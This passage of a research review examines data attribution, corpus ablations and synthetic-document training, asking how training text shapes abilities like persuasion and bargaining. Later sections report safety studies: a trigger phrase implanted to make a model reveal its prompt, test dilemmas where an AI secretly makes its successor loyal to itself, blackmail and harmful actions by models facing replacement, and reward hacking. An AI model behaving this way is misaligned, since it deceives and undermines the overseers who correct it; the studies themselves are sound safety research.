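Later work by Deng and colleagues reduced some of the errors. They measured the effect of omitting an example from one training step and rerunning the rest of training. For GPT-2, accounting for the AdamW optimizer raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. The best results came from the lowest learning rates, where the linear approximation is more accurate. A poor result with one formula therefore doesn't show that the whole approach fails, although these experiments don't test the effect of changing the seed.

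Even accurate influence scores may be of little use if removing the documents they identify has no visible effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of changing the same fine-tuning examples: deleting them, counting them twice, and rewriting their responses. They used influence functions to choose which 2.5% of the examples to change, and mainly studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses had much larger effects, and usually worked better on the influential examples than on random ones.

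The results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter model's refusal of harmful requests. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher is better. "Helpful" examples are predicted to encourage refusal, and "harmful" ones to discourage it. With the data unchanged, the model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
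|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Counting the helpful examples twice should have raised the score, but the score fell. Rewriting them to discourage refusal halved the score. This shows that changing these examples is a good way to teach the model new behavior, which could be useful to a developer, but it does not show that their original responses taught the model to refuse. Deleting them tests that, and it lowered the score less than deleting random examples did.

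In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested several behaviours, including a social one, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples, then removed the 10% or 25% that various attribution methods ranked highest and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this reduced the behaviour no more than removing random examples did. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings", but removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

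Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples chosen by a probe or a language-model judge reduced it, and adding such examples to a dataset of coding problems brought it back. Luo and colleagues removed far fewer examples and selected them by influence, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this one.

Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly elicits an assistant persona that the model learned earlier, along with its associated habits. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced many of the behaviours, including a liberal lean and a tendency to present both sides of an issue, which supports this explanation. When they started from the model before midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. But they thought fine-tuning had taught that behaviour rather than elicited it, so elicitation can't be the full explanation.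 The effect could instead be spread over too many examples for filtering to work.

To check that their methods could work in principle, they also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language-model judge ranked highest reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. Removing those that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced it only to 12.2%, barely better than the 13.9% from random removal. As in the experiments by Li and colleagues, reading the examples or comparing internal activity worked better than influence functions when the cause was a recognisable kind of text.

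### Disagreement among attribution methods

If different attribution methods gave similar rankings, the choice between them would matter less. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, then used every method to score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

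Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, while those from the same family agreed more, but often only moderately. The pattern was broadly the same across models and datasets, so it is unlikely to be specific to one experiment. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) had already found very small correlations between sentence-embedding similarity and other methods, and a large overlap between the top-ranked training examples of some related methods.

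Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, only pairings of a shared-word method with an embedding method exceeded 65%.

They argue that methods with different overall rankings can still agree about pairs of documents, and so could sometimes replace each other. But their test exaggerates this agreement because it fits a separate prediction rule for every query, and the rule can reverse the first method's order. One method's ranking can therefore count as predictable from the other's even when the two consistently disagree. A researcher who wanted to replace one method with the other would need to know when to reverse the ranking.

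Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models without the selected documents, so their results don't show which family of methods is right. But the results do mean that a claim such as "novels support social reasoning" could depend on the method used. A shared-word method might favour texts about similar situations, while a gradient method might favour texts with a similar answer format.

### What carries over to social skills

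The test that Sindlinger and colleagues used requires that researchers can filter out the property and that the model learns it from particular examples, not from combinations of many. Even facts only partly meet these requirements, and persuasion and bargaining probably meet neither.

No simple filter can identify the text that teaches persuasion. Advertisements and speeches are easy to find, but most other genres contain persuasion too, and removing all these genres would change the corpus so much that the retrained model would differ in many other ways. Sindlinger and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem and did not remove every sentence that mentions France, because that would have deleted too much of the corpus.

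Persuasion and bargaining combine several abilities. Someone selling a car has to know what it is worth, work out what the buyer wants, and choose when to make a concession. A model might learn these from price guides, fiction and customer emails, without any document that shows all three. Retraining the model without one of these sources would then show whether that source was necessary, but no set of examples would contain bargaining as a single skill.

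Retraining checks are more promising for some parts of social reasoning. For example, a model's tendency to expect a false belief after the word "thinks" is narrow and has a clear test, and it may come from a recognisable pattern in ordinary sentences. Researchers could remove or rewrite sentences with that pattern and train a new model. This would test one component of how models respond to passages about beliefs, not their general ability to understand people.

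Dai and colleagues' method is less demanding because it doesn't require a filter for everything that teaches the skill. Researchers could score a corpus for its effect on belief questions, remove the top 2.5%, and compare the damage with that from random removal. But the test only works on a model that has the skill. Even the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was slow to learn about false beliefs, so researchers can't run this test on hundreds of models with 67 million parameters.

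Researchers studying social skills may not need accurate influence scores for single documents if the scores for large groups are reliable. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) provides some evidence that group scores are reliable, from a model with 152 million parameters. For each of four stretches of training on web text and mathematics, researchers retrained the model without each of 48 random groups containing 1% of the data. They then compared the change in the model's loss with predictions from a trajectory method. The median correlation was 0.99 in three of the stretches. It was 0.86 in the stretch where the model first began to answer accurately, which matters most for explaining where a skill came from.

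This success may not extend to groups chosen by topic. Removing a random 1% of the data leaves almost all the documents about any given subject, so the model can still learn from similar text, but removing every page about social life removes that similar text too. Adding up the scores of single documents doesn't account for this, and the topic scores that Matlin and colleagues computed had already failed to predict the damage from unlearning. A stronger test of group scores would be to remove a whole high-scoring topic from pretraining, retrain the model several times, and compare the damage with that from removing an equally large low-scoring topic.

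## Pretraining again with data removed or added

Researchers can choose which text to remove in an ablation, such as fiction or debate, without using influence scores. *Dolma* (2024) describes a public training corpus whose developers used ablations to decide what to include. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on changed and unchanged versions of the data, for up to 150 billion tokens, with the same architecture and training settings.

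### Designing the experiment

Researchers must first decide which text to remove or add, and defining it by subject is often too loose. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) reports fine-tuning experiments in which generated stories improved a model's theory of mind only if they required reasoning about beliefs, not just keeping track of the state of the world. If the same is true of pretraining, an ablation of social reasoning should target passages in which people believe different things, rather than every passage about people.

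Researchers then have to find this text in a corpus too large for anyone to read. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages by topic and format, but categories like these are broader than most skills. For a narrower target, researchers can have a strong language model label a sample, then use those labels to train a classifier small enough to run on the whole corpus.

Mistakes by the classifier that selects text for removal bias the result. Suppose that 10 billion tokens of a corpus contain persuasion, and that a model's persuasion score rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in such text. A classifier that finds 80% of it leaves 2 billion tokens, so the score falls by only 3.5 points. One that finds 99% leaves 100 million tokens, and the score falls by 10 points. Missed text therefore makes the effect look too small. Wrongly flagged text can have the opposite effect, for example if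 the classifier also removes most product reviews and the model becomes less persuasive because it knows less about products.

The replacement text can also hide part of the effect. If debate forums add 6 points to a score relative to neutral text, and the interviews that replace them add 4, the measured effect is 2 points. The replacement should have the same number of tokens as the removed text, and matching the number of sentences doesn't ensure this. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes grammar experiments in which every filtered corpus had the same number of lines, but one had 4.2% fewer tokens than the full corpus, presumably because the removed sentences were longer than average.

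Every run should have the same number of steps and learning-rate schedule, and each version of the corpus needs several runs because results vary with the random seed. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even from runs with identical starting parameters and data order, which they attribute to how training is distributed across GPUs.

Testing checkpoints during training shows whether removing the data prevented a skill or only delayed it, and whether the run was long enough for the skill to appear. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that reasoning about false beliefs appeared late in the training they followed. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, also found that it appears late and only in large enough models. If the model is too small or the run too short, an ablation would compare two models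 that both perform at chance.

### Adding and removing facts

Nadkarni and colleagues used this design to study how models learn facts, but repeated only short stretches of early pretraining. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For the removal experiments, they chose questions that a model had just learned to answer, replaced relevant documents in the stretch of data before that point, and trained on the stretch again. For the addition experiments, they chose questions that the model would learn to answer in the next stretch and moved relevant documents forward to see whether it would learn the answers sooner.

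The table shows accuracy on the chosen questions from three tests of knowledge, when the researchers used keyword search to find the relevant documents.

| Model and test | Removal: same data again | Removal: documents replaced | Addition: same data again | Addition: documents moved forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| 1 billion, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
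| 1 billion, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
| 7 billion, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| 7 billion, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| 7 billion, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

Every change was in the expected direction. But models trained without the relevant documents still did much better than the 25–28% they would have got by always giving the most common answer, and models trained with the extra documents still got many of the questions wrong.

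The "same data again" columns show why an ablation needs a repeated run as its baseline. For the removal experiments, the researchers chose only questions that the original models had answered correctly. When they repeated the training with the same data, accuracy fell to between 78% and 90%. If they had compared the runs with documents removed to the original models, they would have attributed this loss to the missing documents too.

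In another experiment, the researchers used simple facts that link two names, such as France and Paris. Replacing the documents that mentioned both names lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the baseline. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the models from learning the facts, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

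The models may have learned the remaining facts from earlier parts of training, which the researchers left unchanged. The searches were also imprecise. GPT-5 judged that between 10% and 61% of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. A search for documents that teach persuasion would probably do worse, because such documents don't have to contain any particular words.

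### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to know whether filtering training data could keep dangerous abilities out of a model. Those abilities only appear in larger models than they could afford to train, so they tried to remove medical ability instead, while preserving related abilities such as biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages.

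The experiment compared two kinds of filter. A document filter deletes every page that the classifier labels medical. A token filter targets only the medical words and phrases on a page, and it was tested in two versions. In one, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

Rathi and Radford measured the damage by calculating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text only as well as the filtered one. For the largest models, this was about 1/30 of the compute with the document filter and less than 1/7,000 with the placeholder version of the token filter. Both filters had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine did not drop noticeably.

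The figures of 30 and 7,000 exaggerate the advantage of token filtering, because each filter used the threshold at which its own classifier worked best, and the two were not equally strict. For a fairer comparison, the researchers varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then trained models with 521 million parameters on the remaining text. When the two filters reduced performance on medicine by the same amount, the token filter reduced performance on biology less.

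When the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier by catching more of the target text, but the model then loses more of its other abilities.

Persuasion is probably scattered through documents, which favours filtering individual tokens over whole documents. A novel may contain one scene in which someone talks a friend into lending money, and a document filter would have to delete the whole book to remove it. Rathi and Radford give a similar example from GPT-2, which picked up some French from short quotations in English pages. Token filters would also allow more precise experiments, such as excluding the persuader's lines from training while the model still learns how listeners react, or excluding the reactions while it still learns to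 write the arguments.

Deciding which tokens to filter would be harder for social skills than for medicine. Rathi and Radford's classifier looked for medical knowledge, but they acknowledge that a model can gain an ability from text that contains none of the relevant knowledge. This seems to have mattered little for medicine but could matter much more for social skills, since Dai and colleagues found that indirect evidence can contribute more to grammar than direct examples do.

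### Changing the balance of the remaining text

Removing one kind of text makes everything else a larger share of the corpus, and this can affect a skill too. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied a simple rule in models with 11.5 million parameters: after "Sue cried because", the next word should be "she". One model trained on web text followed the rule 94% of the time by step 925 and almost never by step 3,500, although examples of the rule kept appearing in its data. It still wrote "he" after "Tom cried because". Its general preference for "he", the more common pronoun, had overridden the rule. In nine runs on simple children's stories, where examples of the rule were far more frequent, the models never lost it.

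Li and Sreedhar then edited the stories, changing "she" to "he" after girls' names. No model lost the rule when they changed 44% of the cases, but every model did when they changed all of them. The effect was more gradual for the choice between "a" and "an". Accuracy fell from 96% to 67% when they changed half of the relevant uses of "an" to "a", to 29% with three quarters changed, and to zero with all of them changed.

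These edits turned examples of a rule into counterexamples, which is a stronger change than deleting them. Li and Sreedhar infer that filtering a corpus could eliminate a rare rule without deleting any example of it. The results on web text make this plausible, but Li and Sreedhar did not test it by filtering. The problem may also be limited to small models. Among the public Pythia models, larger models lost less of the pronoun rule, and the loss had disappeared by 410 million parameters.

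In the reverse experiment, Li and Sreedhar added examples of the pronoun rule to the web text, at up to three times the density that had preserved the rule in the stories, but no model reliably recovered it. Removal and addition experiments can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same kind of text, even when that text clearly matters.

A similar competition could affect tests of social reasoning. When a model reads "Ed thinks", its association between "thinks" and false beliefs competes with the information about what Ed saw. Removing fiction might change how often "thinks" introduces a false belief in the remaining text. The model's score would then change even if it had learned nothing from fiction about tracking what people know.

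### Running ten experiments at once

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, put ten experiments into a single training run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 3.7 billion, or 1.8%. One experiment inserted facts about fictional entities, another inserted answers to benchmark questions, and a third taught the model to reveal its prompt when it saw a trigger phrase. For comparison, they used the original OLMo 2 model, which had the same training without the experiments. They estimated each experiment's effect as:

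outcome with all ten experiments − outcome with none

This equals the experiment's own effect only if the other nine don't influence the outcome. To check for interference before the main run, the researchers briefly continued training a partly trained model on text that included about 1% data from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all ten. They repeated this for each experiment and put the results in a table, with a row for each experiment's data and a column for each outcome. Numbers off the diagonal indicate interference. A final row shows the effect of adding all the data together.

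The test can detect interference. When the researchers applied it to benchmarks, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference in the ten experiments, although the test wasn't suitable for the one on memorisation. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reached the same conclusions. The changes also had little effect on the model's general ability. The changed model got 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions right, compared with 55.51% for the original.

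This is good evidence that the method works for small, unrelated changes, but weaker evidence about interactions that build up over a long training run, because the interference test trains the model for only a few steps. Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend the design for outcomes that are very sensitive to small changes in the data. They warn against experiments that change a large share of the corpus and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours.

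Removing all fiction would therefore be unsuitable, but adding a few million tokens of negotiation transcripts could work. The experiment on mathematical reasoning is encouraging. Replacing just 0.09% of the data with synthetic problems clearly improved the model's performance on such problems, including some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. However, the ability appeared only in models with at least 546 million parameters. Testing negotiation and persuasion data in the same run would be risky, since either could improve both skills.

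Researchers can also test the effect of adding texts without a full pretraining run. *Pretrain Experiments*, the software that accompanies the paper, continues training from an existing OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 checkpoint and inserts texts at chosen positions. This measures the texts' effect on a model already trained on earlier data, so it can't show whether the model would have lacked the skill without similar texts in that data.

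### Ablations of social text

The closest experiment to an ablation of social text is in *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes of up to a billion parameters and with three seeds. One corpus is a version of Dolma, and another is the same version without Reddit, a forum site full of argument and personal advice. Reddit provided about 89 billion of the roughly 3 trillion tokens, or 3%, in the corpus that *Dolma* describes.

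SocialIQA was one of ten tests that Magnusson and colleagues used, but the main text of their paper doesn't report SocialIQA scores for the models trained without Reddit. Ai2 has released the models, so researchers could run this comparison, or try other social tests, without new pretraining.

Such a comparison could only detect a large effect. For some corpora, accuracy on most tests had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds. With that much noise and three runs per corpus, the formula n ≈ 16/d² implies that Reddit would have to change the score by about 4.6 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Magnusson and colleagues also found that SocialIQA was difficult to predict at every scale, so small models were a poor guide to which corpora would give larger models the best scores.

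Measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, instead of its accuracy, shows differences between the corpora more clearly, even for small models. However, a model trained on Reddit could score higher just because it has read more text in the style of the answers. Influence scores based only on the right answer have the same problem.

Studies of data mixtures show how little room small models leave for an effect on SocialIQA, on which guessing gets a third right. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 64 models on different mixtures of 17 sources, and *Domain2Vec* (2025) compares six ways of choosing a mixture:

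| Study | Parameters | Number of mixtures | Lowest SocialIQA score | Highest SocialIQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RegMix* | 1 billion | 64 | 32.4% | 33.9% |
| *Domain2Vec* | 106 million | 6 | 33.9% | 35.6% |
| *Domain2Vec* | 290 million | 6 | 36.4% | 37.4% |

The billion-parameter models were essentially guessing, so we can't tell from their scores whether some mixtures improve social reasoning more than others. The same models scored between 33.0% and 43.4% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, so the mixture clearly mattered for a skill the models had begun to learn.

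Other researchers train very small models on the amount and kind of language a child might hear. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model trained only on conversations between children and their caregivers. The researchers tested whether it could tell an appropriate reply from an inappropriate one, and concluded that dialogue alone was not enough to make it communicative. The result doesn't show whether removing dialogue from a mixed corpus would harm a model.

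The study also points out that standard preparation of these small corpora splits conversations into separate sentences, so the model is trained on replies without the remarks they answer. Removing "dialogue" from a corpus prepared this way would remove only short, informal sentences, because the conversations would already have been broken up.

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) provides a suitable outcome measure for small models. Its test, adapted from a psychological study of children, uses short exchanges to check whether a model recognises violations of conversational norms, such as being truthful and relevant. The researchers tested only existing models. A follow-up experiment could train pairs of small models, with and without intact conversations in their training data, and compare their scores on this test. This would take little compute and would show whether dialogue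 teaches an early part of social reasoning.

### An ablation for persuasion

None of these studies measures persuasion or bargaining. An ablation for persuasion would need to separate the text that teaches people's reactions to arguments from the text that only contains arguments. It could compare five versions of a corpus:

| Version | Persuasion with a reply, such as debates and sales conversations | Persuasion without a reply, such as speeches and advertisements |
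|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | Kept | Kept |
| No replies | Replaced | Kept |
| No monologues | Kept | Replaced |
| Neither | Replaced | Replaced |
| Replacement control | Kept | Kept |

The "neither" version is essential because either kind of text may be enough to teach the skill without the other. The replacement text should match the removed text in topic, format and length, but contain no attempts to persuade. In the replacement control, the same amount of replacement text would take the place of neutral text, to show whether it has an effect of its own. Researchers should also check a sample of the remaining text to estimate how much persuasion the classifier missed.

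Each model would then need the same brief post-training to follow instructions, with no persuasive examples in it. The main outcome would be how much more people's opinions change after reading the model's arguments than after reading neutral text. Every model should receive the same list of facts about each question. Otherwise, a model that had lost many opinion articles might do worse because it knew less about politics. The researchers should also record how often each model argues as instructed, so they don't mistake refusals for a lack of skill. Tests of grammar and general knowledge would show whether the removal had damaged the model more broadly.

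The experiment would need many listeners and several training runs. If d is the difference in persuasiveness between two versions, in standard deviations of individual opinion change, then:

standard error of d ≈ √(2 × (s²/R + 1/N))

Here R is the number of runs per version, N is the number of listeners per version, and s is the standard deviation between runs, in the same units as d. A pilot study would have to measure s. If it is 0.05, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 requires:

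| Runs per version | Listeners per version |
|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough |
| 5 | About 7,300 |
| 8 | About 3,100 |

Three runs of each version are too few, however many people take part, because the results vary too much between training runs. Eight runs of each would require 40 trained models and about 15,500 listeners, plus the group that reads neutral text. Using the same seeds for every version could reduce these numbers. A smaller first step would be to train only the "full corpus" and "neither" versions, because if those two don't differ, the effect of each kind of text is unlikely to be worth measuring separately.

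If the models differ, fine-tuning them all on the same thousand or so persuasive arguments would help explain why. If the difference disappears, a small dataset can supply most of what the removed text taught. Pretraining on that text probably gave the model something that a little fine-tuning can't replace if the difference remains.

A bargaining ablation could follow the same plan, with haggling, job offers and contract talks as the target text. Other models could act as buyers, which would make the outcome much cheaper to measure. The buyers should come from several model families, and failed negotiations should count towards the score.

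## Adding synthetic documents to training

Researchers can have a model write documents to their specification, then train another model on them. They can generate two sets of documents that differ in one respect, add equal amounts to separate copies of the same training data, and compare the resulting models. For example, sellers in one set of stories could ask what a buyer needs before naming a price, while the same sellers in the other set name a price straight away. Natural text rarely isolates a single difference like this, because sellers who ask questions probably also differ from other sellers in what they sell and how they write. Researchers also know exactly how much of the target text they added, whereas removing it from a corpus usually leaves an uncertain amount behind.

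Adding synthetic documents to training tests whether a kind of text is enough to change a model, not whether similar text produced the skill in existing models. Even if a billion tokens of synthetic negotiations make a model better at bargaining, existing models may have learned to bargain from novels or customer emails.

### Writing the documents

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a typical method. A model writes 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each that all support a chosen claim, such as a false tip for baking cakes. Another model then trains on these 20 million tokens as if they were ordinary pretraining text. This concentrated training biases the model's internal activity towards the claim. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduces the bias, but also affects how strongly the model learns the claim. A model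 trained this way may therefore differ from one that learned the same claim from text scattered across the web.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models accepted a false claim more readily when the synthetic documents were consistent with one another and clearly reinforced it. Realism mattered much less. Replacing fictional experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing every sign of credibility, made little difference. Natural writing about people is far less consistent, since flattery may succeed in one novel and fail in another. Synthetic documents may therefore have more effect per token than the natural text they imitate.

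### Stories and articles about AI behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data describes AI systems behaving badly. They used models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion.

The test has 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on publications about AI safety. Each question describes a situation facing an AI and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

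Other models wrote documents about an AI in a situation similar to the one in each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. For each question, they wrote an average of about 2,800 positive documents, in which the AI takes the better action, and about as many negative ones, in which it takes the misaligned action. The documents included research papers, news reports and science fiction. The writing instructions for the two sets differed only in which action the AI took. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text in both pretraining and midtraining for the models that received them.

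The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus negative documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus positive documents | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is an ablation, so it provides the only direct evidence here of the natural text's effect. It suggests that ordinary writing about AI caused some of the misaligned choices. However, the filter used a list of terms designed to miss as little as possible, and it removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including many technical ones about machine learning. The researchers replaced them with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus. Some of the effect could therefore come from losing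 technical text rather than stories about dangerous AI.

The positive documents had a much larger effect than filtering, while the negative ones had a small effect that did not extend to the textbook questions. Many other interventions might also have changed the model's behaviour, so the effect of adding positive documents doesn't show that a lack of them caused the original model's misaligned choices.

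The experiment measures tendencies, including deception and sycophancy, rather than skills, so its results are not evidence that synthetic text can teach a model to persuade.

### Timing and post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. They also trained models that received the synthetic documents only late in training, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage afterwards. Both late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth of the full dose. These are the results on questions with matching documents, without any instruction about how to behave in the post-trained models' prompts:

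| Documents added | When | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 35% |
| None, text about AI filtered out | | 31% | 31% |
| Negative | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Negative | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Negative | Extra stage | 74% | 46% |
| Positive | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Positive | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Positive | Extra stage | 1% | 15% |

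Adding negative documents throughout training made the model slightly worse than the unfiltered one before post-training, but better afterwards, with 27% misaligned choices against the unfiltered model's 35%. The researchers suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. If so, the timing of the exposure must matter too, because models that saw the negative documents only late in training remained worse than the unfiltered model.

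A study of social skills could run into the same problem. If researchers added manipulative sales talk to pretraining and tested only the base model, they could misjudge the direction of its effect on the finished assistant.

Tice and colleagues say that adding positive documents only in midtraining captures most of the benefit. This is true before post-training, when the midtraining-only model did better than the model with positive documents throughout. After post-training, it kept about half of that model's advantage over the unfiltered model (11 of 22 points), or about 80% when the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with the extra stage, which mixed equal parts synthetic documents and repeated midtraining text, kept at least 90% in both cases.

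### How far the results can be trusted

The researchers generated the positive documents from the test questions, so the model may have just learned how to answer that kind of question. Their main reply is that misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. This rules out simple memorisation of individual dilemmas. But a single language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks, so the textbook questions only test whether the improvement extends to fairly similar questions.

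Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of fiction about admirable characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. These worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers acknowledge that the main reason may be that the targeted documents were more similar to the test, but they also point out that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. Training on short, dense articles about an AI's behaviour in everyday situations would help separate these explanations.

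The positive documents also did not protect models from the effects of harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all of them became broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining. Geodesic Research, which ran the study, has since called alignment pretraining "not a one-size-fits-all solution".

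The multiple-choice format is a smaller problem. Small models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers presented every question in both orders and in four wordings. They also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to familiarise the models with the format. When they tested the questions on GPT-5.2, it chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI, so the questions do distinguish the two kinds of behaviour. But choosing a letter is much easier than behaving well through a long conversation, and the researchers say their models are too weak for more realistic tests.

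Each model also comes from a single training run, because a run cost about $35,000. Tice and colleagues cite other work suggesting that training is fairly stable across seeds, but their error bars reflect only differences between prompts. More convincingly, all six models they trained with positive documents, using three different timings and both filtered and unfiltered data, chose the misaligned action between 1% and 9% of the time before post-training. Chance is very unlikely to explain that consistency, but it could explain the 6-point effect of the negative documents and perhaps also the reversal after post-training.

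### Anthropic's work on values and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used synthetic documents to change how Claude models behave. Some were about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and others were stories about AI systems acting well. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

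Fiction worked better in Anthropic's experiments than in those by Tice and colleagues, but the results are hard to compare because the models, tests and later training were all different. Anthropic also combined its stories with documents that stated the intended values directly.

About 12,000 of Anthropic's stories, totalling 30 million tokens, were close to training in social skills. Their characters set healthy boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the stories often described what a character was thinking. Adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers did not report whether the model became better at handling difficult conversations. They also don't know whether the psychological content mattered, because any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked. Training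 on a second set of stories, with equally kind characters but none of these psychological skills, would test this.

A simpler experiment shows how documents can change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different synthetic documents. One set attributed a preference for certain cheeses to their affordability, and the other attributed the same preference to their connection with America. They then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences. The first model preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. These results are averages over four seeds.

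In a more realistic test, the team gave models access to a company's email and let them discover that they might soon be replaced. Training on documents about the intended values, then fine-tuning on example conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. As with the two corpora described earlier, neither the documents nor the conversations worked nearly as well alone. However, with enough fine-tuning examples that included written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents.

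Synthetic documents do not always change behaviour in this way. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after it learns to exploit flaws in its reward. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented such exploitation as helpful to developers, who could then fix the flaws. This training did not prevent the broader misalignment.

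### Testing social skills with synthetic dialogue

The same design could test whether a kind of conversation teaches a social skill. The comparison documents should be social too, to separate the effect of skilful behaviour from that of the subject matter. For bargaining, a model could write three versions of each scenario:

| Version | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Responsive | The seller finds out what the buyer values and uses it to propose a trade |
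| Unresponsive | The buyer reveals the same information, but the seller ignores it and they simply split the difference |
| No dialogue | An article gives the same facts about the goods, the prices and what buyers want |

Comparing the first two versions would show whether examples of responsive bargaining matter, and comparing the second and third would show whether ordinary haggling teaches anything beyond facts about the market. All three should have the same number of tokens, and the researchers should test several amounts of synthetic text. The models should then negotiate over new goods with unfamiliar buyers, since multiple-choice questions about negotiation might only show that a model can recognise a good move.

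False-belief stories for teaching social reasoning would need matching true-belief versions, or the model could learn to expect a false belief whenever "thinks" appears.

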